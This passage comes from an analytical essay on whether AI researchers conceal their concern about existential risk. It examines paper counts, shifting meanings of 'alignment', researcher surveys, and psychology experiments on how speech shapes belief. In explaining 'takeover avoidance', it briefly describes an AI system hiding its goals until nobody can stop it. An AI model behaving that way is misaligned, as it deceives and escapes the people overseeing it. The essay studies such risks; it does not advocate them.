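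They then grouped documents that cite the same works and found ten clusters. AI was one of the largest, with climate change close behind. The AI cluster shares many references with a cluster they call "Foundations", which contains conceptual work by philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Papers in the AI cluster often appear in the journal AI & Society. The people who write openly about existential risk from AI therefore seem to draw on philosophy and often publish outside machine learning conferences, although the cluster also includes Critch and Krueger's technical agenda.

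This method is badly suited to finding mentions of existential risk in machine learning papers. Jehn and colleagues dropped documents that shared too few references with the rest, along with whole clusters on other subjects, such as illnesses that threaten one person's existence. They then reviewed 1,105 documents. This filtering could easily have removed a conference paper that mentions existential risk once and cites fifty papers on neural networks.

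Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed a narrower set of 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. If they are right, some conference reviewers would have rejected such papers for lack of evidence, even without any prejudice against the subject.

Counts of "AI safety" papers are easier to find, but they vary enormously with the search. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025 with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. The 2026 classification found more safety papers than that at the three conferences in 2025 alone, because a paper can be about safety without using either phrase there.

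*AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an essay contest entry by BellardiaLemonus, comes closest to a count of how often papers use the vocabulary of AI safety. A search of a large preprint server for exact phrases from 2000 into 2022 returned 67 results for "AI safety", compared with 50,513 for artificial intelligence. The essay treats this as a sign of neglect, which is only partly fair, because many researchers were working on related problems under other names. A wider search for AI safety, interpretability or explainability found 560 preprints in about one year.

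None of these people counted how often "existential risk", "superintelligence" or "loss of control" appeared in machine learning papers each year. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) did a similar count for the press, and reports that the share of news articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it had more than tripled since the 1980s. The trend in papers may be different, because journalists didn't have to satisfy conference reviewers.

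It is therefore unknown whether machine learning papers ever stopped using such words, though it seems more likely that they had hardly started. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger compared their agenda with earlier ones and found no direct discussion of existential risk in either *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or the agenda attached to the 2015 open letter. They found none even in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute agenda that had "superintelligence" in its title and warned of "catastrophic damage". If the institute's own researchers left the phrase out, its absence from an ordinary conference paper is weak evidence about the author's fears. Researchers who toned down their papers probably did so while drafting, in which case a count of published papers would not detect the change.

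### How "alignment" changed its meaning

Counting papers that use the word "alignment" would give a very misleading answer, because the word spread as its meaning widened. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces its earliest uses, from about 2014 to 2016, to people writing about highly advanced future AI. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback, described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who co-wrote that paper, were already working on alignment in the earlier sense, so the wider meaning did not come only from outsiders.

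Jha and colleagues distinguish three aims that researchers now call alignment. Task reliability means that a system does what people want it to do. Social judiciousness means that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance, which is closest to the original meaning of alignment, means preventing a system from pursuing outcomes people would not want, perhaps while hiding its goals until nobody can stop it.

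These aims can conflict. Training a chatbot to make up fewer facts improves its reliability and may reduce the spread of misinformation, but someone worried about AI takeover might object that it makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. A count of papers that use the word "alignment" would include a paper on this training along with one on how to catch a system with hidden goals. It would also include papers on matching pictures with their captions, which computer vision researchers call alignment too.

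By 2023, the term "alignment" covered some of the topics that researchers had once named in its place. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, lists robustness as one of alignment's four objectives, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality, so a paper on robustness could now count as an alignment paper without any changes.

According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), "alignment" suggests moral harmony between people and machines to the public, but in technical work it usually means something much narrower, such as training on people's preferences. Experts can retreat to the narrow meaning when challenged. A company could benefit by letting people believe that it is protecting humanity when it is mostly making a chatbot more polite. This would be rewording in the opposite direction from Hanna's. But the meaning could also have widened without any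 strategy. Some researchers had developed training on human feedback with advanced AI in mind, and when it proved useful for ordinary products, people kept calling it alignment.

### How to count the words

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) is a good model for a vocabulary count. It tracks words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". The researchers chose their terms in advance, included variants such as "delves" and "delving", and divided each year's counts by the number of publications that year. They started in 2015 to avoid mistaking an older trend for an effect of ChatGPT.

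A count of papers on existential risk should start around 2012, before Bostrom's book and the 2015 letter, and cover the full text of every accepted paper. Abstracts can omit the risk, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's did at ICLR by leaving out loss of control. Researchers should finalize the list of search terms before seeing any results. The list should include explicit terms ("existential risk", "x-risk", "human extinction", "superintelligence", "loss of control"), vaguer ones ("catastrophic risk", "tail risk") and the respectable alternatives ("robustness", "reliability", "trustworthy").

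The result should be the number of papers per thousand that use a term at least once, so that one paper with 200 mentions doesn't dominate. Totals would be misleading because the conferences have grown so fast. If 30 papers had used "existential risk" in 2019 and 100 in 2026, the total would have more than tripled, but the rate would have fallen from 11.1 to 8.3 per thousand.

Counting terms in introductions separately from those in methods sections would help distinguish a change in wording from a change in research. If the explicit terms became more common in introductions while the methods stayed much the same, authors had probably become more open about the kind of work they were already doing. Impact statements and position papers need their own counts, because NeurIPS and ICML introduced them partway through the period and either could produce a sudden jump. The counts should exclude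 reference lists and the standard wording of the NeurIPS checklist, which would otherwise add the same words to thousands of papers.

Some terms also have to be checked because they have more than one meaning. "Loss of control" can refer to an aircraft, and "takeover" to the moment when a driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. For "alignment", two people could read a random sample of each year's papers that use the word and sort them by meaning, without knowing the year or the authors. Suppose that 50 papers per thousand used the word in 2019 and 10% of those, or five per thousand, were about AI escaping human control. If 300 per thousand used it in 2026, but only 3% of those in that sense, that would be nine per thousand. Use of the word would have grown sixfold, while the share of papers using it to discuss AI escaping human control would have less than doubled.

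The sample has to be fairly large. If the readers looked at 200 of the papers from 2026 and found six with the original meaning, the true share could be between about 1% and 6%. The rate would then be between about 3 and 19 per thousand, and they couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen since 2019. If they looked at 1,000 papers and again found 3%, the range would narrow to roughly 6 to 13 per thousand, which would be enough to show a rise if they had measured the 2019 figure precisely.

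Finally, the count should follow individual authors, because the explicit terms might have become more common only through newcomers, while people already in the field in 2015 remained as guarded as ever. If the people already in the field began to use the terms in papers whose methods had hardly changed, that would be good evidence that they had been holding back, although some might only have started to worry later.

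## What probabilities do AI researchers give, and have they moved?

Surveys come closer to showing what researchers believe than papers do, since papers show what researchers are willing to publish. In the largest survey of AI researchers about extinction, in 2023, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. A year later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Both results can be true because the first team asked how likely such an outcome was, while the UCL team asked for researchers' greatest worry.

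### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the last two surveys. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023, it added ICLR, two broader AI conferences and a journal, and offered each participant $50; 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2016 response rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

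Every participant was asked to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end of the survey, each participant also received one of several randomly assigned questions about extinction. These questions did not ask participants to assume that such machines would exist. All of them covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so nobody can tell how much of an answer was about extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes that extinction may account for only a small share, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

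| What participants judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

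The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as the real figures in the second row. The median describes the typical respondent fairly, but it doesn't show that nearly half of the survey's respondents said 10% or more.

Participants gave the event in the last row a higher average probability than the broader event in the second row, though it can't be more likely. If people lose control of advanced AI and humanity dies out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The 2022 averages had the same inconsistency (20.5% against 15.7%). Different people answered the two questions, but chance would produce a gap as large as the one in 2023 less than 1% of the time. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. Whatever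 the reason, a three-point difference between two surveys means very little if the wording differs.

Respondents might also write 5% when they think the probability is tiny. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. That's a good answer for the median, but it would be better to test the other wording on AI researchers.

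### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

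He is right about the question that everyone got. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. She would answer 10%, although she puts the overall chance of disaster by this route at only 4%. But the extinction questions didn't assume that the machines would be built, and the average answers to them were higher, so the assumption can't have produced the alarming numbers.

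A survey's questions can also suggest a danger to participants without assuming that it exists. Participants had spent several minutes thinking about superhuman machines before they reached the extinction questions. AI Impacts points out that half of them had been thinking about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. The anonymized data are public, so anyone could check whether that half gave lower probabilities of extinction than the other half.

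Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. More detail might well have changed the answers, but judging by the answers about loss of control, it could have raised them.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering, and they surely don't in a survey that takes about 16 minutes. AI Impacts accepts that the numbers are rough and often inconsistent, but says they are good enough to disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. The survey supports that modest conclusion, because even a quick guess is evidence of what someone believes, though it is poor evidence of what will happen.

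### The people who didn't answer

Dietterich's refusal illustrates a different problem. If researchers who find the questions silly refuse to answer them, the remaining answers will overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the final page, and that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. It calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried.

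A larger group of 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as Dietterich presumably did. On the question about the long run, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If all 492 would have given it a lower chance, that share would fall to about 49% and the median to just below 5%. Even this implausibly unfavourable assumption about their views would hardly change the headline figure.

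That leaves about 15,000 people who received the invitation but never opened the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, though it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, so Margaret Mitchell was right to suspect that senior people answer less.

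Their absence seems to have made little difference. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% for all respondents. Those with over 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

Better evidence comes from the AI Impacts respondents who had hardly considered the subject. They said they had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most, so they probably didn't fill in the survey out of fear. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%, while the median among those who had thought about the subject a lot was 9%. The gap is much wider in an appendix table on the long-run question, where 34% of the first group and 71% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole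 sample, because almost nobody in the remaining third of the sample could have given such an answer if all three figures were right.

This evidence doesn't prove that the 15,000 people who didn't answer agree with those who did. But for the true median to be close to zero, the two groups would have to differ sharply in a way that isn't reflected in their seniority, employer or interest in the subject.

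### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL objected to asking researchers for probabilities because they thought the practice hid the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. In June and July 2024 they emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints since 2020. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand and put each in up to three categories.

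Malicious use came first with 10.6%, then misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this a clear corrective to media hype, but adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

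That group got its own category, alignment and control, with 4.0%. Three smaller categories also contain some answers close to the argument for existential risk: advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent under "safety" wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". The five categories add up to 12%, which is too high an estimate because some answers fall into two of them and others have nothing to do with catastrophe. The share of researchers whose main worry was something like losing control of AI is probably between 3.4% and 12%.

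O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. The higher figure is the share of those invited who started the survey (7,595 people), and the lower is the share included in the analysis (4,260 people, or 4.3%). Both are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in its own survey, and O'Donovan's team didn't pay participants. Their sample could therefore easily be less representative, though it isn't obvious in which direction it would be skewed.

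Even if both samples were perfect, both results could be true, because the same person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. When a survey asks for people's greatest worry, a danger that everyone takes seriously can get hardly any votes. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction without asking respondents to compare it with other dangers.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of the participants who rated eleven possible dangers said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme". The sample these participants came from gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. Among respondents who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5%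 chance. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

It is still strange to believe that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fake news. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 400 million lives. One explanation is that people worry more about things that are already happening, or that they might be able to do something about. It is also possible that many respondents came up with 5% because somebody asked for a number, and haven't used it since.

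Some answers in the 2023 survey fit that second possibility, that a belief can be sincere and still have little influence on what someone does. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would give people what they ask for and not what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

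### How much depends on who answers

In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%. A February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk produced a median of 25%. The questions were not identical, but most of the difference must come from who was asked, so an accurate headline about what "experts" think could give almost any number in that range.

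Views also differ among machine learning researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

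Researchers who know more about AI safety seem to be more concerned about the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, drew 111 responses from 1,090 invitations. Most respondents accepted catastrophic risk as a proper subject for their colleagues, and those more familiar with the ideas of AI safety were more concerned. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. Vael Gates's interviews are slight evidence for persuasion, since about half of the interviewees said months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But Gates presented the arguments to them in person, while researchers who read about AI safety on their own have usually chosen to.

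Where researchers work may also matter. In interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical than company researchers of explosive growth, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. Company researchers may know more because they see the strongest models first, but they also have a financial interest in believing that progress will be fast. In 2023, AI Impacts found no such divide on extinction, with a median estimate of 5% in both universities and industry. The two findings are compatible, since someone can expect very rapid progress and still expect it to go well.

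### What authors wrote and what they answered

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write about the future effects of their work, and hardly any seem to have mentioned extinction. In 2022, AI Impacts asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the long-run effects of AI, and 48% of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

If authors in 2020 had the same views, and a typical paper had four authors who formed their views independently, then about 93% of the papers (1 − 0.52⁴) had at least one author who would have given such a number. The impact statements are therefore almost useless as a guide to what their authors believed about AI in general.

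NeurIPS had asked only about the paper itself, so the authors weren't necessarily hiding anything. Four people also had to agree on the impact statement. AI Impacts contacted authors who had published in 2021, and only 17% of them answered. AI Impacts also showed its respondents the words "human extinction", while NeurIPS left authors to think of extinction themselves.

The 2022 answers were both private and prompted, so comparing them with the 2020 statements doesn't show which difference mattered more. The UCL survey helps to separate the two. Its respondents also answered privately, with no reviewer or co-author to see what they wrote, but that question didn't mention extinction, and only 3.4% brought it up. The prompt therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between the 2020 statements and the 48%.

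If 3.4% of the 2020 statements had mentioned existential risk, Nanayakkara and colleagues would have found about ten in their sample, perhaps enough to count as a theme. The true share in 2020 was therefore probably lower. Concealment could explain the difference, but so could events in the four years between the two texts, when ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of researchers signed a public warning about extinction.

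In 2022, NLP researchers accurately guessed one another's views on catastrophe, which also suggests that they concealed little. AI Impacts could measure concealment directly by adding Clark and colleagues' question about reluctance to its survey.

### Have the numbers moved?

Between 2016 and 2023 researchers changed their minds, as a group, about several things, but their median estimate of disaster stayed where it was.

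| AI Impacts surveys | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Respondents became less hopeful and more supportive of safety research. In the year after the 2022 survey, they also moved their forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier. One might have expected the earlier date to make the technology seem more dangerous, since it leaves less time to prepare.

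The median can miss changes in opinion, though. People like round numbers, and when many of them answer exactly 5%, opinion can shift a good deal before the median moves. In 2019 a different team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The lower figure could reflect a real dip, or a few dozen people choosing a different round number.

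After 2022, the average chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, talk of extinction entered the news and became much easier to defend in public. If stigma had been holding down researchers' survey answers, their estimates should have risen. The means barely changed on the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years. One went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the other, about losing control of AI, went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

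Respondents dropping out of the 2022 survey may explain part of the fall. AI Impacts defends its method with figures from 2023, but in 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about the long run. If the other 179 all found the subject ridiculous and would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%. That is still above 9%, so even in this extreme case dropouts account for only about two thirds of the fall. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 is an unlikely cause, because researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML had much the same opinions as the rest.

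AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". The newest published figures in the series are from October 2023, and they quickly became outdated. Respondents then expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. By September 2026, the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society were describing models that had solved open questions at the forefront of research. Since respondents misjudged mathematics so badly, they have presumably revised some of their other estimates too.

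Researchers' preferences about the pace of AI development show signs of changing. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Later, about four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

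Researchers may well have become steadily more cautious, but these figures are hard to compare. A researcher who is happy with the present speed would reject "as quickly as possible" in the UCL survey without wanting anyone to slow down. The 2026 result is specifically about frontier systems, and each survey questioned different people. The number of safety specialists included could change such a figure a lot. Preferences about speed are also not estimates of extinction risk, since someone who puts extinction at 1% might want to slow down because of jobs.

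Individual researchers have also become more outspoken. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has said publicly that he sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In 2023, 47% of those who anonymously answered AI Impacts' broadest extinction question, which also covered disempowerment, gave 10% or more. Nanda's willingness to give a similar figure under his own name is a sign of openness, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate has risen.

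Paul Christiano, who worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, does seem to have changed his view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that he "now sees" a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Even this change could be mainly about timing. Someone who has long expected serious danger from advanced AI will call it near once he expects advanced AI soon, even if he thinks it no more likely to end badly than before.

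In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed in years could sign for the same reason. Signing also didn't require giving a probability, so the count shows only how many people were willing to sign.

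None of the surveys can show how many individuals changed their minds, because each team questioned a largely different set of people. The median can shift as people enter and leave the field, and it can stay the same when individuals change their minds in opposite directions. It was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, which could happen if nobody had reconsidered, or if a third of the field had become more worried and another third less.

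Surveying the same people again would detect changes in opinion much better than surveying a new sample. Suppose a team asks 1,000 researchers and 40% give extinction at least a 10% chance. A year later it asks a different 1,000, and 44% do. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the team can't be confident that opinion has changed. If it had instead returned to the original 1,000, it might have found that 120 had risen to 10% or above and 80 had dropped below it. The overall change is still four points, but chance would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 200 times. The team would also know that 200 people had crossed the 10% threshold.

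Some of those 200 would have changed their answers only because they were in a different mood. To find out how many, the team could ask a few hundred participants the same question twice within two weeks, when hardly anyone has had a reason to reconsider, and compare how much their answers change with the change over a year. The team would have to link each person's answers without recording names, perhaps through a code each participant chooses, because otherwise researchers who fear for their reputation would be the most likely to refuse.

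## Does moderate language change private belief?

Even repeatedly surveying the same researchers couldn't show by itself why someone's estimate had fallen. Hanna, the invented researcher who privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, could write about hospital scanners for ten years and still think 20%, or years of careful wording might gradually lower her estimate. Psychologists have tested several ways that speech could change belief, though mostly on students and on questions much less serious than extinction.

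### Arguing against one's own view

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell a waiting woman, who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know how much anyone had been paid asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who weren't asked to tell the woman anything, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

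Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "that was boring" and "I just said it was fun". A student paid $20 has a good reason for the lie, but a student paid $1 doesn't, so he eases the discomfort by deciding that the pegs weren't so bad. Festinger and Carlsmith treated the discomfort as depending on D/(D + C), where D is the weight of the thoughts that clash with what the student said and C is the weight of the thoughts that justify it. To use invented weights, if D is 1, raising C from 1 to 9 lowers the ratio from a half to a tenth.

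Applied to machine learning, this has the odd implication that a severe stigma should protect private belief better than a mild one. If Hanna tells a panel audience that the idea of extinction is silly because she is sure that naming it would end her career, she can explain her words to herself without changing her belief. If she risks only a slightly lower chance of getting a paper accepted, she may find it easier to conclude that she never believed in the danger all that much.

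The evidence was thin, with only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded 11 of their 71 students, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring, so they were probably among the least likely to have changed their minds. If both had been kept and had rated the tasks at −5, the $1 average would have fallen from 1.35 to about 0.8.

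Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Someone who could easily have said no has less of an excuse for complying, so she should change her mind more. In a 1983 study of this kind, with ten students per group, the difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for social psychology.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that study with improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, and recruited 4,898 students. In most laboratories the subject was a rise in tuition fees, which hardly any student wants. Experimenters told one group to write arguments for the rise. They asked a second group for the same arguments after reminding them that taking part was completely voluntary. A third group was also free to refuse, but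 wrote about other policies the university might look into. Everyone had five minutes to write.

Students who got the reminder felt much freer to decline than those who didn't (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). But the two groups' opinions were almost the same, so the study did not reproduce the classic effect. Support for the fee rise, also on a nine-point scale, averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations.

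A smaller difference remained between the students who had freely argued for the fee rise, against their own view, and those who wrote about other policies. The second group rated the rise at only 2.14, which was 0.26 standard deviations lower. Most of the students had also given their opinion a week or more earlier. Since then, the two groups that argued for higher fees had each moved about one point towards supporting them. The group that wrote about other policies had moved about half a point, which may be because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Arguing for higher fees therefore seems to have shifted opinion by about half a point, and the average student who did so was still firmly against paying more.

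It isn't clear why the essay had any effect. Vaidis and colleagues found that students who argued against their view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who had felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards, which counts against the idea that discomfort pushed them into agreement. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments and finding some of them convincing. This idea is older than dissonance theory. Festinger and Carlsmith mention experiments by Janis and King in which people who had to improvise a speech changed their opinion more than people who only heard it or read it aloud.

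Vaidis and colleagues varied choice, not money, so they did not test the $1 and $20 result directly. Still, both experiments rest on the idea that people change their minds when they lack an excuse for what they said, and Vaidis and colleagues found no support for that idea in their much larger study. The odd prediction about mild and severe stigma is therefore doubtful too.

A student's essay is only slightly like a research career. The students wrote for five minutes and gave their opinion immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the half-point change lasted. A researcher might repeat the same moderate language for twenty years, which could multiply the effect or make the words so routine that she stops paying attention to them. She also knows the arguments about AI far better than most students know university finance, so she is less likely to think of a good argument that is new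 to her.

A more basic difference is that the students argued for something they opposed, while most researchers who reword their work write about something else. Hanna's paper on hospital scanners contains no argument that extinction is unlikely, so she is closer to the students who wrote about other policies. The experiment bears more on a researcher who privately worries but goes on panels to argue that nobody should worry, especially if she improvises her arguments.

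### Shaping a message for an audience

People can also change what they remember by describing it to suit a listener. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the original experiment, which Higgins and Rholes published in 1978. Participants read about a man whose behaviour could look good or bad. In the standard version, Michael sees his decisions through however long it takes and rarely changes his mind, even when he should. Participants then described him to someone who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him. Those whose audience liked him tended to call him persistent, and those whose audience disliked him tended to call him stubborn. When asked to reproduce the original text as exactly as possible, participants remembered it with the same bias as their messages, even after two weeks. People who expected to send a message but never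 wrote it did not show this bias, so knowing the audience's opinion was not enough to produce it.

This result has a better replication record than the one about free choice, although none of the studies cited here is as large as the 39-laboratory test. Echterhoff and colleagues list five replications, three of which Higgins co-wrote. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025), by a team in Tianjin, reports the same pattern among 70 Chinese students. Its effect on memory was so large that a bigger study would probably find a smaller effect.

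*Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) reviews a 2008 experiment that is the most useful one for researchers who reword papers on purpose. The experimenters offered some participants money to suit their message to the audience. On a scale from −5 to +5, this group's messages for friendly and unfriendly audiences were 4.2 points apart, compared with 2.1 points among people given the usual instructions. Yet the paid group's memories were almost the same for both audiences (0.29 and 0.30), while the unpaid group's differed (1.06 and 0.13). People who exaggerated for fun shaped their messages even more, and their memories didn't shift either.

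Higgins and colleagues conclude that a message changes its author's own view only if she is trying to reach a common understanding with her audience and trusts that audience as a guide to the truth. In several studies, German students adapted their descriptions for a Turkish listener, but their memory of the original text did not shift towards what they had told the listener. This memory bias returned in full when the experimenters gave the listener more authority, for instance by having three Turkish students agree and by making the person described also Turkish. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) found in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* that people who write for two audiences with opposite opinions adapt to both, but their memory shifts only towards the audience with which they feel they share a view of the world.

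If the same holds for researchers, Hanna can put hospital scanners in a grant application without much risk of changing her 20% estimate, because she knows why she is doing it and doesn't regard the panel as an authority on extinction. Playing down her worry at lunch is riskier. When colleagues whose judgement she respects all agree with the milder version, she is in the same position as the people whose memories did shift.

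Other people's agreement may itself affect what a researcher believes. *If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,342 people chose between job applicants alongside a stranger who was in fact a computer program. When this partner agreed with a choice, participants then described the chosen and rejected applicants in ways that fitted the choice better. Agreement could reinforce alarming views as well as moderate ones, so a researcher who spends her evenings with people who all expect catastrophe could end up surer of it than her reasons justify.

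None of these participants was estimating a probability, but an older experiment comes closer. Echterhoff and colleagues describe how Muzafer Sherif, in the 1930s, put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which seems to wander because the eyes move. Each group quickly settled on a shared estimate of how far the light had moved. These estimates differed between groups, and people kept to their group's estimate when they later judged alone. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI either, so a department could plausibly settle on 2% in much the same way.

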